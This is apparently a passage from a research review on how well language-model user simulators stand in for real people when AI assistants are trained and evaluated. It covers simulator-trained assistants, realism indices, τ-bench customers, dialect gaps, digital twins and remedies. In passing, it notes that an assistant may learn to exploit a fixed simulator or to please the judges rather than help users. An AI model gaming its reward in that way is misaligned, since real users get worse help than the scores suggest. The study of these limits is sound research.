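|---|---|---|---|
| RPuser1 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 11.9 |
| RPuser2 | 19.1 | 17.3 | 13.6 |
| RPuser3 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 15.7 |
| SFTuser | 20.2 | 21.6 | 21.7 |

All four assistants look about equally good when they talk to RPuser1. With the fine-tuned simulators, the RPuser1-trained assistant loses about 40% of its gain. The SFTuser-trained assistant keeps its full gain with every simulator in the table.

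When SFTuser played the user, the gap between the SFTuser-trained and RPuser2-trained assistants widened in longer conversations. Both scored lower in later rounds, but the RPuser2-trained one declined faster. When RPuser2 played the user, the gap stayed about the same. In the human trial, the SFTuser-trained assistant also tended to win more often in later rounds, but the results for individual rounds are too uncertain to confirm this.

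Testing with an unfamiliar simulator correctly predicted which assistant people would prefer, and costs much less than a trial with people. However, it predicted the size of the benefit poorly. The RPuser1-trained assistant gained 12 points with SFTuser, but people liked it no better than the original, possibly because the same two judges scored both the training and this test. Some of the gain may therefore reflect the judges' preferences rather than better help for users.

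### Using the recordings without a simulator

A developer with enough recordings to fine-tune a simulator could also train the assistant on them directly. Suh and colleagues tested this option with the same judges and learning algorithm. Instead of talking to a simulated user, the assistant read part of a real conversation and wrote the next reply, which the judges scored.

On WildBench, the assistant trained directly on recordings beat the original assistant in 67.9% of comparisons and beat the three trained with role-playing simulators in 57% to 63%. It won 49.3% against the assistant trained with SFTuser, a fine-tuned simulator, which is effectively a draw.

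WildBench favours direct training because it also scores a single reply to a fixed conversation, so it cannot reward an assistant for asking a question that leads to a better answer two messages later. In full conversations with the five simulators, the SFTuser-trained assistant scored between 0.9 and 2.2 points higher than the one trained directly. This advantage is small, and people did not compare the two assistants, so it is unclear whether they would notice the difference. Suh and colleagues also did not train an assistant with live users, so their results do not show how much is lost by simulating them.

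The results may not carry over to other assistants or languages. The assistants in the study had 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and people tested only the larger size. A stronger assistant may already handle vague or impatient users well and so gain less from the training. All the conversations were in English.

Longer training could also cause problems for a fine-tuned simulator. SFTuser learned how people reply to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and it stays fixed while the assistant changes, so the risk of model exploitation grows. Suh and colleagues suggest either starting short simulated exchanges from the middle of real conversations, much like the branched rollouts of Janner and colleagues, or retraining the simulator on new conversations with people. Short exchanges would give the assistant less opportunity to learn to ask questions that help later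 in the conversation, and new conversations would require some of the human effort that simulation was meant to save.

A restaurant could not use SFTuser as it is to train its booking assistant, and would probably need transcripts from its own customers or those of similar businesses. People write differently when they want a specific service than when they chat with a general assistant. Simulated customers for such services may also have to follow several pages of instructions about their situation and the available options, whereas SFTuser learned from one short summary per conversation.

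## Comparisons of simulated people with real people

Another way to judge a simulator is to give simulated users and people the same task with the same agent, then measure how differently they behave. This doesn't require training an agent, so one study can cover dozens of simulators. In the trial by Suh and colleagues, by contrast, people tested assistants from only two simulators.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

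*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared real people with language models playing customers in τ-bench. In this benchmark, an agent handles customers' requests for an airline or an online shop, and has to follow the company's rules and update its database. Normally, a language model plays the customer from a written description of what the customer wants. For the comparison, 451 people from Prolific played the customers, covering all 165 tasks three times with a different group of people each time. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

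To summarise the differences, Zhou and colleagues devised the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. It starts from simple features of the customers' messages, such as the share that contain "please" or "thanks". If a feature averages M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, for a score of about 7. People used polite words in 15.3% of messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, for a score of about 48.

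The first four parts of the index are averages of such scores:

- D₁, communication style, such as message length and politeness
- D₂, information pattern, meaning how much the customer reveals and how early
- D₃, clarification, such as questions and expressions of doubt
- D₄, reaction to errors, meaning emotional language, accusations and changes of plan.

The fifth part concerns how often the agent succeeds. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty and compute the expected calibration error,

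ECE = sum over groups of (share of tasks in the group) × |success with simulator − success with people|.

If two thirds of the tasks show a difference of 10 percentage points and the rest a difference of 15, the ECE is about 0.12. The last part, which they call Eval, compares ratings. After each conversation, the participant filled in a survey about the agent, and the language models rated the same conversations. Eval is 100 minus the average difference between the two, as a percentage of the rating scale. The index is then

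USI = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6.

The table shows the parts for three of the simulators, and for the groups of people compared with one another.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen2.5-7B | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 35.2 | 30.8 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 70.9 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 75.4 | 56.8 |
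| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 74.8 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 86.0 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.3 | 67.4 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 69.5 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all 31 simulators, and most of its shortfall came from style and ratings. Except among OpenAI's GPT models, more capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. For instance, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

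Differences of a few points mean little, because the index depends on arbitrary choices. Communication style has eight features and reaction to errors has three, so each feature of reaction to errors counts more than twice as much. Rare behaviour also has a large effect. UserLM-8B sounded certain in 10.6% of its messages and people in 1.0%, which gives a score of only 17 for a difference that affects one message in ten. The features come from lists of words and phrases, and the program counts angry words even when the agent has not just made a mistake.

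### Easier customers and kinder ratings

The differences that matter most for training are those that make the agent's job easier. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and to cooperate when the agent went wrong. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer answered in fragments, such as a name and postcode, and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and needed three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight reservation. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested another way to continue.

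The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest ones. It succeeded less often than with people when the customer was played by any of the four models that developers had fine-tuned to imitate users or sound human. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble with following a complicated role, not to greater realism. For example, UserLM-8B opened one conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

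The gap in ratings is a separate problem because it affects the reward. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%, though it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded. An assistant trained on such ratings is rewarded for conversations that people found robotic.

τ-bench's fixed rule for rewards often disagreed with people about whether a conversation had succeeded. The rule gives a reward of 1 if the database ends up exactly as expected, and 0 otherwise. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Both the rule and the people can be wrong. A customer may leave satisfied after the agent has changed the wrong order, and other researchers have found faults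 in some of τ-bench's tasks and rewards.

The people in this study were also playing a role, unlike ordinary customers. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants made too little effort or strayed from their instructions. This probably removed some of the carelessness that simulators lack, so the gap between simulators and real customers may be larger than the study found.

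### Which model plays, and which customers it resembles

The choice of simulator can affect how good an agent appears. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and in 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent.

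They then compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. American participants described their English as either Standard American English or African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak. They calculated the calibration error for each group of people against the same simulated customers. A lower error means the simulator predicted the agent's success better.

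| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American groups was statistically significant and grew with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded in 52.1% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with AAVE speakers, although only 22 AAVE speakers of that age took part. Differences between countries were not significant. Because the agent served AAVE speakers worse, even a perfect simulator of Standard American English speakers would not have revealed the problem. An agent trained with such a simulator would also get no practice in understanding AAVE speakers.

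The agent succeeded less often with simulated customers than with real people on the hardest tasks, and more often on moderately difficult ones. On the hardest tasks, it never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Part of this gap probably comes from the way Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. They classed a task as hardest if the agent failed it in all five simulated runs, which would happen about a third of the time even if its true success rate on the task were 20%. New simulated runs of these tasks would therefore have had a higher success rate. This selection effect changes the size of the calibration errors more than the comparison between groups, because all groups are compared with the same simulated results.

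Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. The customer alone was at fault in 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the real ones. People misunderstood their instructions or did only part of what they had meant to do. If customers rarely make these mistakes during training, the agent has little incentive to learn to check what they want.

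### Twins of individuals

The simulators described so far represent customers in general, but a twin of one person needs data about that person. Researchers usually interview the person or collect survey answers, then put the transcript or answers in a language model's prompt instead of training a model on them. They ask the model how the person would answer a new question and compare its prediction with the person's real answer.

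In the 2024 paper *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues built twins of 1,052 Americans in this way. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, and answered them again two weeks later. People do not always give the same answer twice, so the researchers used the measure

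relative accuracy = (twin's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with their own earlier answers).

The twins matched about 69% of people's answers, and people matched about 81% of their own when asked again, so the twins' relative accuracy was 85%. A twin can score well without capturing what makes people different. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, a twin that always answers yes is right 80% of the time. Twins given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, reached a relative accuracy of about 71%, so the interview added about 14 points.

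*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) created each twin by giving a language model one person's answers to more than 500 questions. It then measured the correlation between the twins' answers and those of their originals, which gives no credit for knowing the popular answer. Across 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, the average correlation was about 0.2, which accounts for 4% of the variation between people. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without any personal data.

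The paper describes five distortions:

- stereotyping, where answers depend too much on the person's demographic group
- insufficient individuation, where the twins resemble one another more than people do
- representation bias, where twins are more accurate for some groups than for others
- ideological bias, where answers lean towards particular views
- hyper-rationality, where twins reason more carefully or know more than their originals.

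The two results are compatible, because a twin can predict most of a person's answers correctly and still miss how that person differs from others. Insufficient individuation is the most worrying of the five for an assistant that serves strangers, because such an assistant needs to practise with a varied mix of customers.

Survey answers are also much simpler than behaviour over a whole shopping session. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, a study by Dakuo Wang and colleagues, compared 40 shoppers with their twins on Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. Each person described their personality, daily routine and shopping habits, then shopped for two products, such as a monitor and a hiking jacket, while a browser extension recorded every click. Bhatia (2026) reports the results in *What 40 real shoppers and their AI doubles revealed*, writing for Prolific, which recruited the shoppers and has an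 interest in concluding that human participants are still needed.

The twins then did the same tasks. They predicted well whether the real people would put something in the basket, with an F1 score of 0.9 (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1), though this is less impressive if most people who are asked to shop choose something. Only 1.3% of pairs chose the same product, which would be one pair out of 80. The average edit distance between the twins' sequences of actions and those of the real people was 0.89, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing matches).

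No twin misclicked, looked at a product over its budget or reported frustration, whereas people did all three. The study would have been more informative if the shoppers had repeated their tasks, as participants did in Park and colleagues' survey. A person might well choose a different monitor two weeks later, so it is unclear how much of the 98.7% mismatch a perfect twin could avoid.

### The spread of behaviour

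The User-Sim Index compares averages, so a simulator that always played the average customer could do well on most of it. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measures whether 24 simulators reproduce the variety of real users. The researchers took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, which Suh and colleagues also used for their simulators, and had each simulator pursue the same goals as the real users.

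A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests and gave background information. Another model turned each description into a list of numbers, and a program sorted the lists into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. In a check, 15 people identified the odd one out of three descriptions 86.7% of the time, so the clusters capture something people recognise.

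If P is the share of real users in each cluster and Q the share of simulated ones, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical. It increases both when the simulator leaves out behaviour that is common among people and when it invents behaviour that is rare among them.

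Two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The simulators closest to real users were Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, which differed from them by 0.246, and UserLM-8B on writing, which differed by 0.411. Most of the simulators behaved much like one another. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected solutions and asked for others as people do, but it left out their terse, businesslike messages and added greetings and thanks.

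Part of this gap may come from using different assistants. The real users mostly talked to older OpenAI models, while the simulated users talked to the newer Qwen3.5, which may have given them less to complain about. Comparing two sets of real users leaves out this difference, so the target it gives is too close to zero.

### Errors that simulators share

Because simulators behave alike, agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured this with survey answers. Six language models answered 60 opinion questions as random people from each of 12 countries. He then split each model's error into three parts:

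error = ā + p + m.

The error component ā is the same for all models and countries, p is the same for all models but differs between countries, and m is specific to one model. Together, ā and p accounted for 58% of the variance in error, and ā made up 65% of that shared variance. Disagreement among the models can reveal only m, because they have the other two components in common.

Disagreement among the models was a better warning sign of an invalid estimate for differences between countries than for a single country's answers, because an error that is the same for two countries cancels when a researcher compares them. Given one valid and one invalid estimate, the invalid one showed more disagreement 87% of the time for differences between countries and 71% of the time for a single country's answers.

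If the same holds for conversations, simulators should be more reliable for comparing two assistants than for predicting how well either will do with people. But the simulator's errors no longer cancel in the comparison once training has favoured the assistant that benefits more from them. Testing an assistant with a simulator it wasn't trained on, as Suh and colleagues did, removes only the advantage it gained from faults specific to the first simulator. If the simulated users in both are more patient than real people, an assistant that frustrates real people will still do well with both.

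### Disagreeing, trusting and leaving

A simulator that matches real people on average may still react to the wrong things. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) selected WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. Each simulator received the conversation up to that point and wrote the user's reply.

When users replied, another language model judged whether they pushed back, meaning they doubted or rejected what the assistant had written or insisted on their own position.

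| User | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

When GPT-6 Luna played the user, it pushed back equally often whether the assistant endorsed or contradicted the user's belief. Its reactions depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. After an endorsement, it pushed back 16% of the time if a judge considered the belief correct and 58% of the time if not. Real users did so 7% and 12% of the time. GPT-6 Luna therefore often argued against the belief of the user it was playing. An assistant trained with it would learn that errors annoy users, but would not learn that being contradicted annoys them too.

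The other simulators reacted to disagreement more like people do, although GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back far too often overall. The figures for the Claude models come from about 200 conversations. Language models did all the labelling, and the main judge detected only about 45% of disagreements in a separate set of conversations, so the true rates may be considerably higher.

Trust is also hard to imitate. In an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., 50 people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on it between 6% and 90% of the time, depending on the subject and how confident the answer sounded. Wang and Hu (2026) gave several open language models the same decision in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* The best model was off by 22.5 percentage points on average, compared with 27.2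 points for predicting the overall human average every time.

That model's estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 for predicting no difference. Wang and Hu had to reconstruct which question went with which wording, and they tested older models with up to 72 billion parameters, so newer models might do better. But an assistant trained with any of these simulated users would get a poor idea of when people believe it.

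The most important reaction to simulate may be giving up. Chen's *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated shoppers with real purchase records. According to Zerhoudi, the simulated shoppers matched the decisions of buyers more closely than those of people who bought nothing, and this was true across several families of models. Huang similarly found that simulators rarely used the option to stop replying. If simulated customers never leave, an assistant trained with them loses only a little reward for each unnecessary question and may learn to ask too many.

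### Attempts to close the gap

The easiest remedy is to change the simulator's instructions. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. It also used emotional language less often instead of more, and the overall index fell.

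Seshadri and colleagues tried two smaller changes. One instruction limited polite phrases to one or two per conversation, and the other gave the simulated customer a typical name and a city from a particular country. Each helped with some groups and hurt with others. The table compares these changes with two remedies that do not rely on instructions.

| Remedy | Measure (lower is better, except for the index) | Before | After |
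|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions, Zhou and colleagues | User-Sim Index | 70.9 | 64.6 |
| Less politeness, Seshadri and colleagues | Calibration error, AAVE | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Less politeness, Seshadri and colleagues | Calibration error, Standard American English | 11.7 | 14.1 |
| Indian name and city, Seshadri and colleagues | Calibration error, India | 18.9 | 11.0 |
| Kenyan name and city, Seshadri and colleagues | Calibration error, Kenya | 15.6 | 24.2 |
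| Mixing two simulators, Mehri and colleagues | Divergence from real users, coding | 0.246 | 0.226 |
| Subtracting a measured bias, Zerhoudi | Average error in survey answers | 0.194 | 0.129 |

Mehri and colleagues picked one of two simulators at random for each conversation. The pair in the table is Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Mixing helps when the two simulators have different gaps, but pairing two similar ones gave a worse result than using the better one alone. The best mixture was still about eight times as far from real users as another set of real users was.

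Zerhoudi's correction achieved the largest improvement that did not harm another group in the same test, but it requires data from real people. He measured the models' average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. For a restaurant, this would mean measuring how much simulated customers overrate the assistant at some branches and correcting the results for the rest. The method corrects estimates but does not change how simulated customers behave, so it would not improve the conversations an assistant learns from.

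Huang's results show that a simulated user can move closer to real users on one measure but not on another. Showing GPT-6 Luna how real users had replied in similar conversations brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs, but not its sensitivity to disagreement. When it was told to use only what the user had shown they knew, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, its pushback differed by 12 points between challenges and endorsements, compared with 10 for real users in the same sample. However, it still disputed challenges mainly when they were wrong. The instruction also described the behaviour being tested, so the model may simply have followed it.

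### Does a simulator have to resemble people to be useful?

These measurements appear to conflict with the trial by Suh and colleagues. UserLM-8B was trained on real users' messages and scores 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, below the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B. Yet people in the trial preferred an assistant trained with a simulator made by the same technique over one trained with a role-playing model.

Simulator size cannot be the whole explanation. UserLM-8B is slightly larger than Qwen2.5-7B, although the two are not versions of the same model. In automated tests, an assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter simulator did nearly as well as one trained with a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter simulator.

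The task is a better explanation. τ-bench customers have to follow detailed instructions and quote the right order numbers, and UserLM-8B learned from ordinary chats. Compared with Qwen2.5-7B, it loses most of its points on information pattern and clarification. Suh and colleagues' simulator continued from a real opening message, so it could not begin by confusing its role with the assistant's. Five simulators that appear in both large comparisons show how much the task and the measure matter:

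| Simulator | Index, customer service (higher is better) | Divergence, coding (lower is better) | Divergence, writing (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 67.8 | 0.343 | 0.537 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.6 | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| UserLM-8B | 62.0 | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 46.9 | 0.247 | 0.531 |

HumanLM-opinion, another fine-tuned model, had the lowest index of all 31 simulators but was almost as close to real users as any of the 24 on coding. UserLM-8B was the closest on writing, the kind of task on which people tested Suh and colleagues' assistants. That result probably overstates how close it is, because its training data overlap with the conversations Mehri and colleagues used for the comparison. Still, the table gives little reason to expect a simulator's rank in customer service to predict its rank in writing.

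The index also counts things that did not matter in Suh and colleagues' training. For example, one sixth of it depends on how the simulator rates the agent, but they used separate models for scoring. UserLM-8B has the third-highest score of the 31 for reactions to errors. Those reactions may help a learning assistant more than a human-like number of dashes does, but this is speculation, since nobody has trained assistants with simulators that differ only in how they react to errors.

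Simulated people who resemble real ones more closely do not always train better agents. In the cooking game, agents that practised with varied artificial partners worked better with people than agents that practised with a model that imitated human players. A simulated customer who is ruder than any real one might likewise teach an assistant to stay calm. A simulator could also match people on nearly every feature and still ruin the training if its simulated people never left a bad conversation.

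These comparisons show how simulated customers differ from people and how the differences change the apparent success of a finished agent, but none measured how the differences affect an agent trained with simulated customers. To find out which differences do harm, researchers would have to change one behaviour at a time, such as how readily the customer leaves, train an assistant with each version, and have people try the assistants. With Suh and colleagues' method, each version would take about three days of training, plus a human trial large enough to detect a difference of a few percentage points.
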